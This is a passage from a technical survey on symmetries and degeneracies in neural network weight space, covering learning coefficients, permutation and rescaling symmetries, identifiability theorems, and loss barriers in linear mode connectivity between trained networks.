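Chen and colleagues confirmed by sampling that the Bayesian posterior moves between polygons as the number of examples grows. Training by gradient descent shows a similar pattern, in which sudden drops in the loss accompany rises in the estimated λ. The similarity suggests a link, but training steps are not the same as additional examples, and Chen and colleagues offer the link as a hypothesis. In this model, the simple count of free parameters doesn't apply to squares, which represent four features, because they lie on boundaries where the loss is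 not analytic.

### Telling a symmetry from a singularity

In the superposition model, one can inspect each parameter to find out why it is free. For a larger network, a partial substitute is to scan the Fisher matrix along a straight line, as Shirodkar (2026) proposes in *Dead Directions*. A direction has order k if moving a distance t along it changes the outputs like tᵏ. *Dead Directions* proves that the growth rate of the Fisher value, which the scan measures, determines k. It also shows that a single direction of order k contributes 1/(2k) to λ when the solution set is smooth there.

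To choose a direction for the scan, Shirodkar looks in each ordinary layer for directions in which either the activations or the backpropagated gradients almost vanish. These are the first two sources in Bushnaq and colleagues' list. The method then combines the results from all layers into one direction through the whole network. It reports an order only if a power law fits the Fisher values with an r² above 0.95.

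Theory predicts the order of a dead unit from its activation function. Scaling the incoming and outgoing weights of a dead ReLU unit by t changes its output by t², so k = 2. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has the same order, and squaring the ReLU raises it to 3. In a linear network where one mode has collapsed in every layer, k equals the number of layers. Shirodkar reports the following orders:

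| Network | Predicted order | Measured order |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks with a constructed dead unit: GELU, squared ReLU, cubed ReLU | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Trained linear networks with 3, 4 and 5 layers | 3, 4, 5 | 3.00, 4.02, 5.07 |
| Vision transformers trained from scratch, GELU | 2 | 2.02 and 2.03 |
| Vision transformers trained from scratch, squared ReLU | 3 | 3.00 |
| Wider transformer on modular arithmetic, GELU | 2 | 1.97 ± 0.06 |
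| Wider transformer on modular arithmetic, squared ReLU | 3 | 2.81 ± 0.18 |

Symmetry directions should have no finite order. In DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer that Shirodkar fine-tuned to classify small images, no hidden unit was close to dead. The scan examined flat directions that came from the architecture. A rotation shared by the query and key matrices had a Fisher value about a million times smaller than that of an ordinary direction, and the matching rotation for the value and output matrices had one about ten thousand times smaller. The slope was 2 because the orbits are curved, as in the two-weight network, so only the small Fisher values distinguished these directions from a dead unit.

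Two coincident hidden units have both kinds of direction. In the scan, the loss does not rise when outgoing weight moves from one unit to the other. When their incoming weights move apart by equal and opposite amounts, the first-order changes in the output cancel, but the curvature of the activation function leaves a change of order t². The scan gives k = 2 for this direction with both GELU and squared ReLU.

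The method works only when a clean dead direction has formed and a detector can find it, because a random direction will almost always look regular. In a deep transformer trained with the optimiser Muon, the near-flat directions were too diffuse, and the quality check rejected both fits (1.13 for GELU and 1.48 for squared ReLU). With AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, adding noise to the targets made the spare units of a small network fit the noise instead of dying, and the scan returned the wrong order. With RMSProp, another common optimiser, the order was close to the predicted 3 even though no unit had died, so a correct-looking order is not enough to identify the structure behind it. Shirodkar expects most language-model pretraining to stop before dead directions form, which would leave the scan with nothing to measure.

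The orders also do not give λ by themselves. For the loss a²b², a scan from the origin along (1, 1) gives k = 2, which suggests a contribution of 1/4, but λ is 1/2. The scan passes through the point where two solution branches cross and misses the volume along the branches. Shirodkar adds the contributions of independent directions and, at a simple crossing, takes the smallest contribution. This method reproduced the known λ and m in all twelve models where the branches could be listed. It failed for wide linear networks, whose solution sets have more complicated crossings.

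### Are architecture-wide symmetries uninteresting?

Some researchers consider architecture-wide symmetries the least interesting part of singular learning theory. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a co-author of the superposition study, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that ReLU rescaling is among the "boring generic symmetries". These symmetries prove that a network is singular, but Murfet would consider them a technicality if they were the only degeneracy. Murfet cares more that different solutions have different amounts and kinds of degeneracy, which a Bayesian learner trades off against accuracy.

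Murfet illustrated this with a loss that has several minima with different loss values. The loss is a sum of ten squares near the lowest minimum and a sum of nine or eight near higher ones. The corresponding learning coefficients are 5, 4.5 and 4, so the less accurate solutions are simpler. Murfet also considers the word "symmetry" too narrow to describe a crossing, where one can move in either of two directions but not both at once.

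The free-energy formula supports this view when all the solutions have orbits of the same dimension g. The symmetry then lowers every solution's complexity penalty by (g/2) log n, so the reduction cancels when we compare solutions of the same network. It still matters when we compare different architectures or estimate how many parameters a network effectively uses. The orbit dimension can also differ between solutions, for example when an attention head loses rank or a ReLU unit's weights all become zero.

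Critics raise a separate objection, which is that a low λ need not mean a simple function. One of their examples is a model of fourth-degree polynomials with 15 weights:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The critics conclude that the model favours f(x) = x⁴ over the constant function f(x) = 1, which looks simpler, because x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient. The constant term uses five weights, which leaves fewer weights free when that term has to equal 1.

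Direct calculation gives a different result. Suppose the data determine the whole polynomial. Each of the five coefficients then adds 1/2 to λ, whether or not its target is zero, because a product of distinct weights has λ = 1/2 in both cases. So λ is 5/2 for every polynomial, including 1 and x⁴. The multiplicity m is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant 1, which gives x⁴ an advantage, but only through the smaller log log n term. If the data consist of the single point (1, 1), as in the critics' version, λ is 1/2 at every solution, because changing θ₁ always changes f(1) to first order.

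This example thus fits Murfet's view quite well, since all its continuous symmetries are architecture-wide and λ doesn't distinguish between functions. The critics' broader point is still correct, as a model with only two weights shows:

f(x) = u³ + vx⁴.

For the target x⁴, the loss behaves like u⁶ + (v − 1)², and λ is 1/6 + 1/2 = 2/3. For the constant target 1, both weights act as ordinary parameters, and λ is 1. The more complicated polynomial has the lower learning coefficient only because the model uses u³ for the constant term. (The model has no weight symmetries, since different weights always give different functions.)

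Defenders of the theory reply that λ measures complexity relative to a given model, and was never meant to measure how simple the function is to write down. It measures how much extra information is needed to make a nearly correct weight setting more accurate. They also accept that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks trained on natural data find solutions that generalise well. That would require showing that low-λ solutions in these networks tend to match the patterns in real data. Redundant units provide a partial link, because a function that needs fewer hidden units leaves more weights free and usually has a lower λ. But this helps generalisation only if small networks model the data well.

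Another objection is that the most singular points may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. For the loss x²y² on the square from −1 to 1, the low-loss volume should in theory concentrate around the origin, where the two lines of solutions cross, as the loss threshold ε shrinks. This happens very slowly because it comes only from a logarithmic factor in the volume. The small square |x|, |y| < 0.1 contains 18% of the low-loss area at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 81% at ε = 10⁻²⁰. If the loss is instead min(|x|, |y|), which has the same solutions but isn't analytic, the share stays near 10% however small ε becomes. The objection is weaker when λ itself is lower at the singular point, because the volume near that point then grows relative to the volume elsewhere as a power of 1/ε.

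ReLU networks have kinks and training data are finite, so researchers have to test whether the most degenerate solutions dominate in a given network. Murfet told Filan that researchers had found distinct stages of development in transformers with about three million parameters, but that it was still unclear how relevant these ideas were to very large models.

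## Permutations and sign flips

Permutations and sign flips are also architecture-wide symmetries, but unlike rescalings they form finite groups. They turn one solution into many separate copies without adding a flat direction to any of them.

### Why the copies are separate

A tanh network with one hidden layer of n units computes

f(x) = s + a₁ tanh(w₁·x + b₁) + ⋯ + aₙ tanh(wₙ·x + bₙ).

The order of the terms makes no difference, so we can arrange the hidden units in n! ways. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), we can also reverse the signs of wᵢ, bᵢ and aᵢ together for any unit. That gives two choices per unit, and n!·2ⁿ transformations in all.

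Let θᵢ be the weights of unit i. Swapping units i and j moves the network a distance of √2‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖ in weight space, and flipping the sign of unit i moves it 2‖θᵢ‖. If no unit is zero and no two are equal or opposite, every combination of swaps and flips except the identity moves the network a positive distance. There are finitely many combinations, so there is a smallest such distance, and no other copy lies closer than that. Rescaling a ReLU unit, however, can give equivalent networks as close as one likes, because its incoming weights can be multiplied by any factor near 1 if its outgoing weights are divided by the same factor.

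Reordering weights and changing their signs also preserves the weight vector's distance from the origin. All the copies therefore lie on one sphere, as Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) showed in *On the Geometry of Feedforward Neural Network Error Surfaces*.

### The effect on volume and free energy

Suppose that only the identity leaves a solution fixed, and that the low-loss volume near it is V(ε). Each copy has a neighbourhood of the same shape. For small ε the neighbourhoods don't overlap, so together they have the volume

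n!·2ⁿ V(ε) ~ n!·2ⁿ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The constant factor has changed, but λ and m have not. Varadarajan and colleagues make the same point about finite groups in general.

The conclusion also holds at a solution that some of the transformations leave fixed. If the stabiliser has k members, we can divide a small ball around the solution into k pieces that the stabiliser maps onto one another. Each piece has the same low-loss volume, so the total is k times that of one piece. For example, the loss x² + y² has eight symmetries generated by swapping x and y and flipping their signs. All eight fix the origin, yet λ is 1 there, as for any regular model with two parameters.

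If the prior treats the copies equally, including all of them lowers the global free energy by log(n!·2ⁿ) compared with including only one. For 512 units this is about 3,040 nats (units of the natural logarithm). With N = 10⁹ training examples, log N is about 20.7, so reducing λ by about 147 would lower the free energy by the same amount.

That is still small compared with the layer's complexity penalty. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the network has 525,312 weights, and λ log N is about 5.4 million nats in the regular case. The copies offset less than 0.06% of this, and their contribution stays fixed as N grows, while the penalty keeps rising. The 12! orderings of twelve attention heads contribute even less, at 20.0 nats.

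The copies can matter more in PAC-Bayes bounds, which are upper limits on a network's error on new data. These bounds grow with the divergence between the prior and the distribution over weights after training. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (2026) considers h interchangeable units, with a prior that gives all orderings equal probability and a trained distribution that concentrates on one of them. The divergence is then log(h!) larger than if the trained distribution were spread evenly over the orderings, which would give the same predictions. For 100 units, the difference is about 364 nats. A common form of the bound adds the square root of the divergence divided by twice the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, 364 nats alone would add 0.13 to the bound on the error rate.

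### When there are no other equivalent weights

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that permutations and sign flips account for all the equivalent weight settings of a tanh network with one hidden layer and one output, provided that the network is irreducible. This requires that

- every hidden unit has non-zero incoming weights and a non-zero outgoing weight, and
- no two hidden units have incoming weights and biases that are equal or exactly opposite.

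Sussmann also showed that a network is irreducible exactly when no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function, as Farrugia-Roberts (2023) recounts in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*.

*Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) gives an elementary proof that also covers networks with several outputs. Suppose two irreducible networks agree on some open region of inputs. Their difference is a sum of tanh terms and a constant, and it equals zero on that region. Tanh functions are linearly independent of one another and of the constant when no two have equal or opposite incoming weights and biases. The terms can therefore cancel only in matching pairs, so each unit in one network corresponds to a unit in the other with the same weights and bias, or with all their signs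 flipped.

The same independence holds when the derivatives of the tanh terms are included. Bioli and colleagues use this to prove that moving the weights of an irreducible network in any direction changes its function to first order. For squared error, if the target is such a network and the inputs cover an open region, the loss curves upwards in every direction at each copy of the target's weights. λ is then half the parameter count, and m is 1.

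Kůrková and Kainen (1994), in *Functionally Equivalent Feedforward Neural Networks*, extend Sussmann's result by characterising equivalent weights in networks with one hidden layer for a much wider range of activation functions. For the logistic sigmoid, σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so flipping the signs of a unit's weights and bias also requires a correction to the output bias.

Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen studied transformations of the whole weight space in tanh networks with any number of hidden layers. According to Farrugia-Roberts's summary, they showed that every analytic transformation that preserves the function is a combination of reorderings and sign flips. The restriction to analytic transformations excludes those that act only on reducible networks. They also described small wedge-shaped and cone-shaped regions of weight space that are enough to search. If the biases are non-zero and distinct,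 one simple way to pick a single copy is to flip every unit with a negative bias and then sort the units by bias.

Fefferman and Markel proved in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* that the function a deep tanh network computes determines its number of layers, their widths and all the weights, up to permutations and sign flips. They extended the function to complex inputs, where tanh has infinitely many poles. The poles of each layer cluster around those of the layer before, so the pattern of clusters shows how many layers there are. Their theorem requires non-zero weights, non-zero biases with distinct absolute values within each layer, and ratios of weights that avoid certain simple fractions. Randomly chosen weights satisfy these conditions with probability 1, but a pruned network with many zero weights does not. *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020)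 later settled the question for tanh networks that don't meet these conditions.

### What changes for ReLU

ReLU units have no sign-flip symmetry, because ReLU(−z) is not −ReLU(z), but they do have a positive rescaling symmetry. In a layer with 512 units, permutations and rescalings together turn one solution into 512! separate surfaces, each with 512 dimensions. The permutations lower the global free energy by about 2,690 nats at any sample size. The rescalings lower λ by 256, which reduces the free energy by about 5,300 nats at N = 10⁹ and by more as N grows.

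*A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proves that for networks with one hidden layer, permutations and rescalings are the only symmetries on a dense set of weight settings. Any other symmetries come from redundant units or, as described earlier, from several units reversing direction while their linear terms cancel.

Ramakrishnan's example of such a reversal is a network with two inputs and three hidden units. It satisfies the conditions of a lemma in *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) but contradicts the lemma's conclusion. The paper's broader conclusion, that permutations and rescalings are the only symmetries on a set of weights with positive volume, still has independent support. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that such a set exists for every depth if the input and all hidden layers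 have at least two units. The functional dimension of these architectures is therefore the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units.

The close link that Sussmann found between redundancy and removable units in tanh networks does not hold for deep ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of weight settings where no unit can be removed, yet each setting belongs to a continuous family of settings that compute the same function. The function does not always determine the depth either. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives an example of a network with two hidden layers that computes the same function as a network with one.

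### Where the copies meet

When two tanh units have equal incoming weights and biases, their outgoing weights a₁ and a₂ affect the network's output only through their sum, so the solutions with a given sum form a line. Swapping the units is a discrete symmetry that reflects this line onto itself and fixes its midpoint, where a₁ = a₂ and the two units are identical.

Such a line can join two copies that would otherwise be separate. Suppose that one unit has incoming weight w and outgoing weight a, and that a spare unit has incoming weight w′ and outgoing weight zero. The units can change places in three steps:

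1. Move the spare unit's incoming weight from w′ to w, which has no effect because its outgoing weight is zero.
2. Transfer the outgoing weight a from the first unit to the spare one.
3. Move the first unit's incoming weight from w to w′, since it is now the silent one.

The function stays the same throughout.

The learning coefficient changes along this path. In a network with one input, one output and no biases, the working unit contributes 1 to λ. While the spare unit is silent and w′ differs from w in absolute value, it adds 1/2, so λ is 3/2. Once the incoming weights are equal, the spare unit adds only 1/4, as in the earlier tanh example, and λ falls to 5/4. Since λ is 5/4 along the whole line and the swap fixes only the midpoint, the drop comes from the equal incoming weights, not from the stabiliser.

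### How the families connect in wider networks

In *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) counted these families for networks without biases whose activation function has no sign-flip or rescaling symmetry. They assume that r is the smallest number of hidden units that can reach zero loss, and that the solution at this width is unique up to permutation. This solution then has r! isolated copies, and adding a single unit joins them into one connected set. In a deeper network, adding one unit to every hidden layer has the same effect.

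To count the pieces of this set, suppose the network has m hidden units. Each unit either duplicates one of the r original units or belongs to a silent group, in which the incoming weights are equal and the outgoing weights add up to zero. Without silent groups, the number of pieces is the number of ways to assign m units to r originals so that none is left out:

G(r, m) = Σᵢ (−1)^(r−i) C(r, i) iᵐ,

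where i runs from 1 to r and C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from r. Allowing u silent units, for u from 1 to m − r, gives the total

T(r, m) = G(r, m) + Σᵤ C(m, u) G(r, m − u) B(u),

where B(u) is the number of ways to divide u units into groups. Each piece is an affine subspace, such as a line or a plane. With one spare unit, the counts are as follows:

| Units needed | Isolated copies without a spare | Pieces with a silent unit | Pieces with a duplicated unit | Total, T(r, r + 1) |
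|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| 4 | 24 | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 39,916,800 | 199,584,000 | 239,500,800 |

Şimşek and colleagues need stronger conditions to prove that these are all the zero-loss solutions. The inputs must cover the whole input space, and the activation function must satisfy a condition on its derivatives at zero that the standard sigmoid does not meet.

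Tanh networks have a similar structure, with sign flips as well. Farrugia-Roberts proves that all the weight settings equivalent to a given reducible network form one connected set. If the function needs at most half of the available hidden units, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two of these settings. The count of n!·2ⁿ separate copies therefore applies only to irreducible networks.

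Duplicating units also produces critical points with non-zero loss. If a network of width r has an irreducible critical point, a network of width m has G(r, m) affine subspaces of critical points with the same loss. These can outnumber the subspaces of minima when the network has only a few spare units, but in wide networks they are greatly outnumbered. When a task needs 30 units and the network has 31, each distinct critical point of a 29-unit network gives 6.6 times as many subspaces as there are subspaces of minima. At a width of 300, it gives fewer than one for every 26,000 subspaces of minima.

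Şimşek and colleagues relate this to the difficulty of training narrow networks. They trained networks to imitate one with four hidden units. Networks with five hidden units reached zero loss from only some of 50 random starting points, while those with 45 did so consistently. But the counts alone can't explain the failures at width five, where each critical point of a three-unit network gives 150 subspaces, compared with 360 subspaces of minima. How often training gets stuck also depends on how strongly each region attracts it, which the counts don't measure.

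In another experiment, all 50 networks with ten hidden units learned to imitate a four-unit network, with losses below 10⁻¹⁶. Şimşek and colleagues classified all 500 hidden units as either copies of the original four or members of silent groups. The silent units included 34 with zero outgoing weights and 54 in pairs whose outgoing weights cancelled.

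## Straight-line paths between trained networks

Two training runs with different random starting weights will usually learn the same feature in different hidden units, even if both learn the same function. To find out how much of the difference between two trained networks comes from this permutation symmetry, researchers reorder the hidden units of one network to match the other, then measure the loss along the straight line between their weights.

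### The loss barrier

For two solutions θ₁ and θ₂, the loss barrier is the largest value, over α from 0 to 1, of

L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − [(1 − α)L(θ₁) + αL(θ₂)].

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the loss barrier between them is close to zero. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) define the barrier as the maximum, along the straight line between the networks, of the loss minus a linear interpolation of the two networks' losses. Because of the subtraction, a steady change from one loss to the other doesn't count as a barrier. In their experiments, the value at the midpoint was within 0.0001 of the maximum, so they reported only the midpoint.

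The loss can have a barrier on the straight line between two points of the same orbit. For the two-weight loss (ab − 1)², the solutions (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both compute f(x) = x, and the loss is zero all along the curve ab = 1 that joins them. The midpoint of the straight line between them is (5.05, 5.05), where ab is 25.5 and the loss is about 600.

For (1, 1) and (−1, −1), even a curved path can't avoid a barrier, because a has to pass through zero, where the loss is 1. The solutions of linear networks with larger square matrices also form separate pieces, distinguished by the signs of the matrices' determinants. Swapping two hidden units reverses such a sign. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) uses this to prove that, when the weight matrices are invertible and the hidden layers have at least two units, a zero-loss path, possibly curved, joins any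 two solutions after a suitable reordering of hidden units.

Entezari and colleagues left rescaling out of their analysis. They argued that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows the gradient on small random batches of data, tends to reach solutions with balanced weights but is equally likely to reach any ordering of the units.

### The single-basin conjecture

Without reordering, barriers are often as large as they can be. Entezari and colleagues measured a barrier as the share of training images that the midpoint network misclassifies, minus the share that the original networks misclassify on average. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units had a barrier of 0.02 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.49 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. ResNet18, an 18-layer image network with skip connections, had a barrier of 0.90 on CIFAR-10, so its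 midpoint network did no better than guessing. Barriers rose with depth. In shallow networks, they rose with width and then fell, peaking near the size at which the network could just fit the training data. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity* finds a similar rise and fall after reordering, in ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn from a teacher network.

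Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for wide enough networks, most SGD solutions belong to a set in which each network's hidden units can be permuted so that no loss barrier remains on the straight line between any two networks. On this view, the many separate minima are permuted copies of a single basin. They proved a version for untrained, randomly initialised networks with one very wide hidden layer.

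Their main evidence for trained networks came from more than 3,000 training runs. They compared the barriers between independent solutions with those between randomly permuted copies of a single solution, and found that they were similar in size. But the barriers could also be similar if there were several basins with barriers between all of them. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) raised this objection in *Git Re-Basin* and set out to find the permutations directly.

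### How weight matching works

The fastest of their three methods, weight matching, permutes the hidden units of network B to bring its weights as close as possible to those of network A. Permuting B doesn't change the length of its weight vector, so this is the same as maximising the inner product of the two weight vectors. With permutations P₁, P₂, … for the hidden layers, the quantity to maximise is

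⟨W₁ᴬ, P₁W₁ᴮ⟩ + ⟨W₂ᴬ, P₂W₂ᴮP₁ᵀ⟩ + ⟨W₃ᴬ, P₃W₃ᴮP₂ᵀ⟩ + ⋯,

where ⟨X, Y⟩ multiplies matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results. Each permutation appears in two terms, one for a layer's incoming weights and one for its outgoing weights. The algorithm optimises one permutation at a time:

1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and hold the order of all other layers fixed. Score every pair of units, one from A and one from B, by the inner product of their incoming weights plus that of their outgoing weights.
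3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is a linear assignment problem, like assigning workers to jobs, and standard algorithms solve it exactly.
4. Move to another layer, and keep cycling through the layers until no pairing changes.
5. Apply the final permutations to B and evaluate the loss at points on the line between A and the permuted B.

The cycling must stop, because every change raises the total and there are finitely many permutations. It may not find the best permutations, though, and Ainsworth and colleagues prove that doing so is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. The method took 3 seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units and 33 seconds for ResNet50.

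A small example adapted from their paper shows why the method has to revisit layers. Two linear networks each have one input, two hidden layers of two units, and one output:

| Weights | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | (1, 1.1) | (1, 1.1) |
| First to second hidden layer (diagonal entries) | 1 and 0.1 | 0 and 1 |
| Second hidden layer to output | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

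A computes x through its first units, and B computes 1.1x through its second units. On the first visit to layer 1, keeping B's order scores 2.31 and swapping scores 2.20, so the order stays the same. In layer 2, swapping scores 1 and keeping the order scores 0.1, so B's units are swapped. On the second visit to layer 1, swapping scores 3.20 and keeping the order scores 2.21, because the units now have to line up with the reordered layer 2. The midpoint network then computes 1.05x, compared with 0.55x without alignment. A method that went through the layers once and compared only incoming weights would swap neither layer.

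For two ResNet50s trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the midpoint network was 51% accurate after full weight matching but only about 7% accurate after a single pass.

### Where alignment worked and where it failed

Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier after alignment between MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. On CIFAR-10, a barrier remained between aligned ResNet20s of standard width, but not between much wider versions. On ImageNet, alignment reduced the barrier between ResNet50s by 67%.

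The method also failed early in training, at some learning rates, and for VGG networks (deep convolutional networks without skip connections) trained on MNIST. These failures don't refute the conjecture, because there are too many permutations to try them all, and an untried one might work better.

Some pairs of solutions have no such permutation. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two small networks that detect whether a point has x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One tests x₂ in its first hidden layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Both classify every point correctly, but none of the four possible permutations gives a straight low-loss path between them. The conjecture must therefore be limited to solutions that SGD finds.

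If trained networks share a single basin after permutation, one permutation per network should align it with all the others at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that earlier evidence supported only a weaker claim, in which a network may need a different permutation for each partner. The barriers among three networks fell with width, which suggests that the stronger claim may hold for wide networks. The paper also found that one permutation can align two networks at every step of their training, so when alignment fails early in training, the search may have failed to find a permutation that works.

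### The collapse of activation variance

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) noticed in *REPAIR* that the hidden units of a midpoint network vary much less across inputs than those of the original networks. This reduced variation, rather than a mismatch of basins, caused part of the barrier that remained after alignment.

In the first layer, the input to a midpoint unit is the average of the inputs to the two original units. If these have the same variance v and a correlation of ρ, the average has variance

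(1 + ρ)v/2.

The correlation between aligned units was typically about 0.4, so averaging them leaves 70% of the variance. If every layer lost the same share, only 3% would remain after ten layers. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but in a 35-layer network Jordan and colleagues found that the variance had fallen almost to zero by the end, so the network gave nearly the same output for every input.

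The REPAIR correction rescales and shifts each unit of the merged network so that its mean and standard deviation equal the averages of those of the original units. This takes about 5,000 training examples. The table gives the accuracy of midpoint networks on test images.

| Network and dataset | Aligned | Aligned, with REPAIR |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet20, 8 times standard width, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
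| ResNet20, 8 times standard width, layer normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| ResNet50, double width, ImageNet | below 1% | 64.2% |

The original ResNet18s had an accuracy of 95.5%, so REPAIR nearly closed the gap. On ImageNet, REPAIR left barriers of 20 percentage points for ResNet50 and 13 for a double-width ResNet50.

Layer normalisation rescales the activations for every input, which may stop the shrinkage from building up. The ResNet20s in *Git Re-Basin* used it instead of the usual batch normalisation, and Jordan and colleagues think this is why those networks reached zero barriers when earlier attempts on standard ResNets had failed. They also acknowledge that a network rescaled by REPAIR no longer lies on the straight line between the two solutions, so its high accuracy supports the conjecture only indirectly.

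### Transformers need rotations as well

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) summarizes the later work as showing that linear connectivity typically fails for raw weights but often appears once researchers account for symmetries. Permutations are not enough for transformers, so Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, also rotate one network's residual stream to match the other's. They compare attention heads by their query-key and value-output products, which a change of basis inside the head doesn't affect.

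One method of aligning two networks first estimates the permutations and the rotation from the weights. A second step, "learned matching", adjusts both by gradient descent to lower the training loss of networks near the midpoint of the path. The second network still computes its original function, because every adjustment is a symmetry.

Theus and colleagues tested small vision transformers with six layers and 256-dimensional token vectors, and two six-layer GPT-2-style language models that they trained on books. The table shows barriers in test loss.

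| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

With rotations, the barrier between vision transformers disappears. The barrier between the language models is 0.41 nats, so the worst network on the line gives the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability that the originals do, on a geometric average. This language result comes from a single pair of models. Learned matching hardly changed the permutations found from the weights, and most of its improvement came from small corrections to the rotation.

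Attention heads also have continuous symmetries. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) rotate each head's query and key matrices, and separately its value and output matrices, to bring them as close as possible to those of another model. This problem has an exact solution, unlike the search for permutations across several layers. They report that this alignment before averaging improves merged language and vision models. For a head of width 64, rotations account for 2,016 of the 4,096 dimensions of all possible changes of basis.

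Even the best rotation can leave an error when one averages the factors. Suppose two heads have query-key products A₁B₁ᵀ and A₂B₂ᵀ. Averaging the factors gives a product that differs from the average of the two products by

¼(A₁ − A₂)(B₁ − B₂)ᵀ.

Rotating one head to match the other makes this term small, but the term is zero only in special cases, such as when one pair of factors agrees exactly. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of rotation matching. Averaging the factors can therefore cause part of the barrier between two transformers, even when their heads' products are similar.

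### Networks built without symmetries

If symmetries cause the barriers, there should be no barriers between networks without symmetries. Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) tested this with two network designs in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*. The first fixes some of each unit's incoming weights at random constants, in a different pattern for every unit, so the units are no longer interchangeable. In the second, a fixed random matrix mixes the units inside the activation function. They proved that both designs remove permutation symmetries and that the second also removes rescaling symmetries. The table shows midpoint barriers in test loss between independently trained networks that share the same constants.

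| Network and task | Standard | Standard, aligned by Git Re-Basin | Fixed weights | Fixed mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 0.93 | 2.52 |
| ResNet, 8 times the width, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.49 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Barriers between networks with fixed weights were lower without alignment than barriers between standard networks with alignment. The networks with fixed weights were often about as far apart in weight space as standard ones, so closeness doesn't explain the lower barriers.

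The modifications also changed training. Lim and colleagues measured the loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its trained weights. The loss never rose for any of 300 ResNets with fixed weights, but it fell steadily for only 26% of standard ones. In Bayesian training, which fits a distribution over the weights, a standard 16-layer network reached 14% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 55% for the version with fixed weights. The modified networks could also take longer to train and tended to overfit less.

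The missing symmetries may not explain all of these changes. The fixed weights worked well only when they were much larger than typical starting values for trainable weights, and the fixed mixing, which provably removes more symmetries, lowered the barriers less. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, explain why removing exact symmetries isn't enough. Real inputs vary mostly in a few directions, so a unit that can't use one pixel can often recover that pixel's value from correlated pixels. So two units with different constraints can still compute each other's features on the data, and training may assign the features to them either way.

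Large fixed weights make the assignment of features to units consistent, because a unit needs large trainable weights to cancel its own constant part and compute another unit's feature. How large those weights must be depends on how far apart the two units' constant parts are on the data. For m units and inputs that vary in k directions, Bürgin and colleagues' lower bound on the smallest such gap scales as √k · m^(−2/k). With 1,000 units, m^(−2/k) is one millionth for k = 1 and 0.87 for k = 100, so low-dimensional inputs leave many units nearly interchangeable.

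Large fixed weights also remove barriers more directly. When the fixed part of a ReLU unit's input dominates, it determines whether the unit fires on most examples, and it is the same in both networks. On those examples, the unit's output is linear in its trainable weights, so averaging the weights averages the outputs. Bürgin and colleagues prove that a layer's deviation from this ideal shrinks like β^(3/2), where β bounds the size of the trainable part relative to the fixed part. But such a network stays close to one with random, untrained features, and they prove that it can't approximate some functions well. The low barriers that Lim and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to the networks learning fewer features.

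### Barriers and degeneracy

A zero barrier after alignment shows that two solutions share a basin up to symmetry, but not that they lie on the same orbit. If they did, a perfect alignment would make their weights identical and the correlation between matching units would be 1, well above the typical 0.4 that Jordan and colleagues found.

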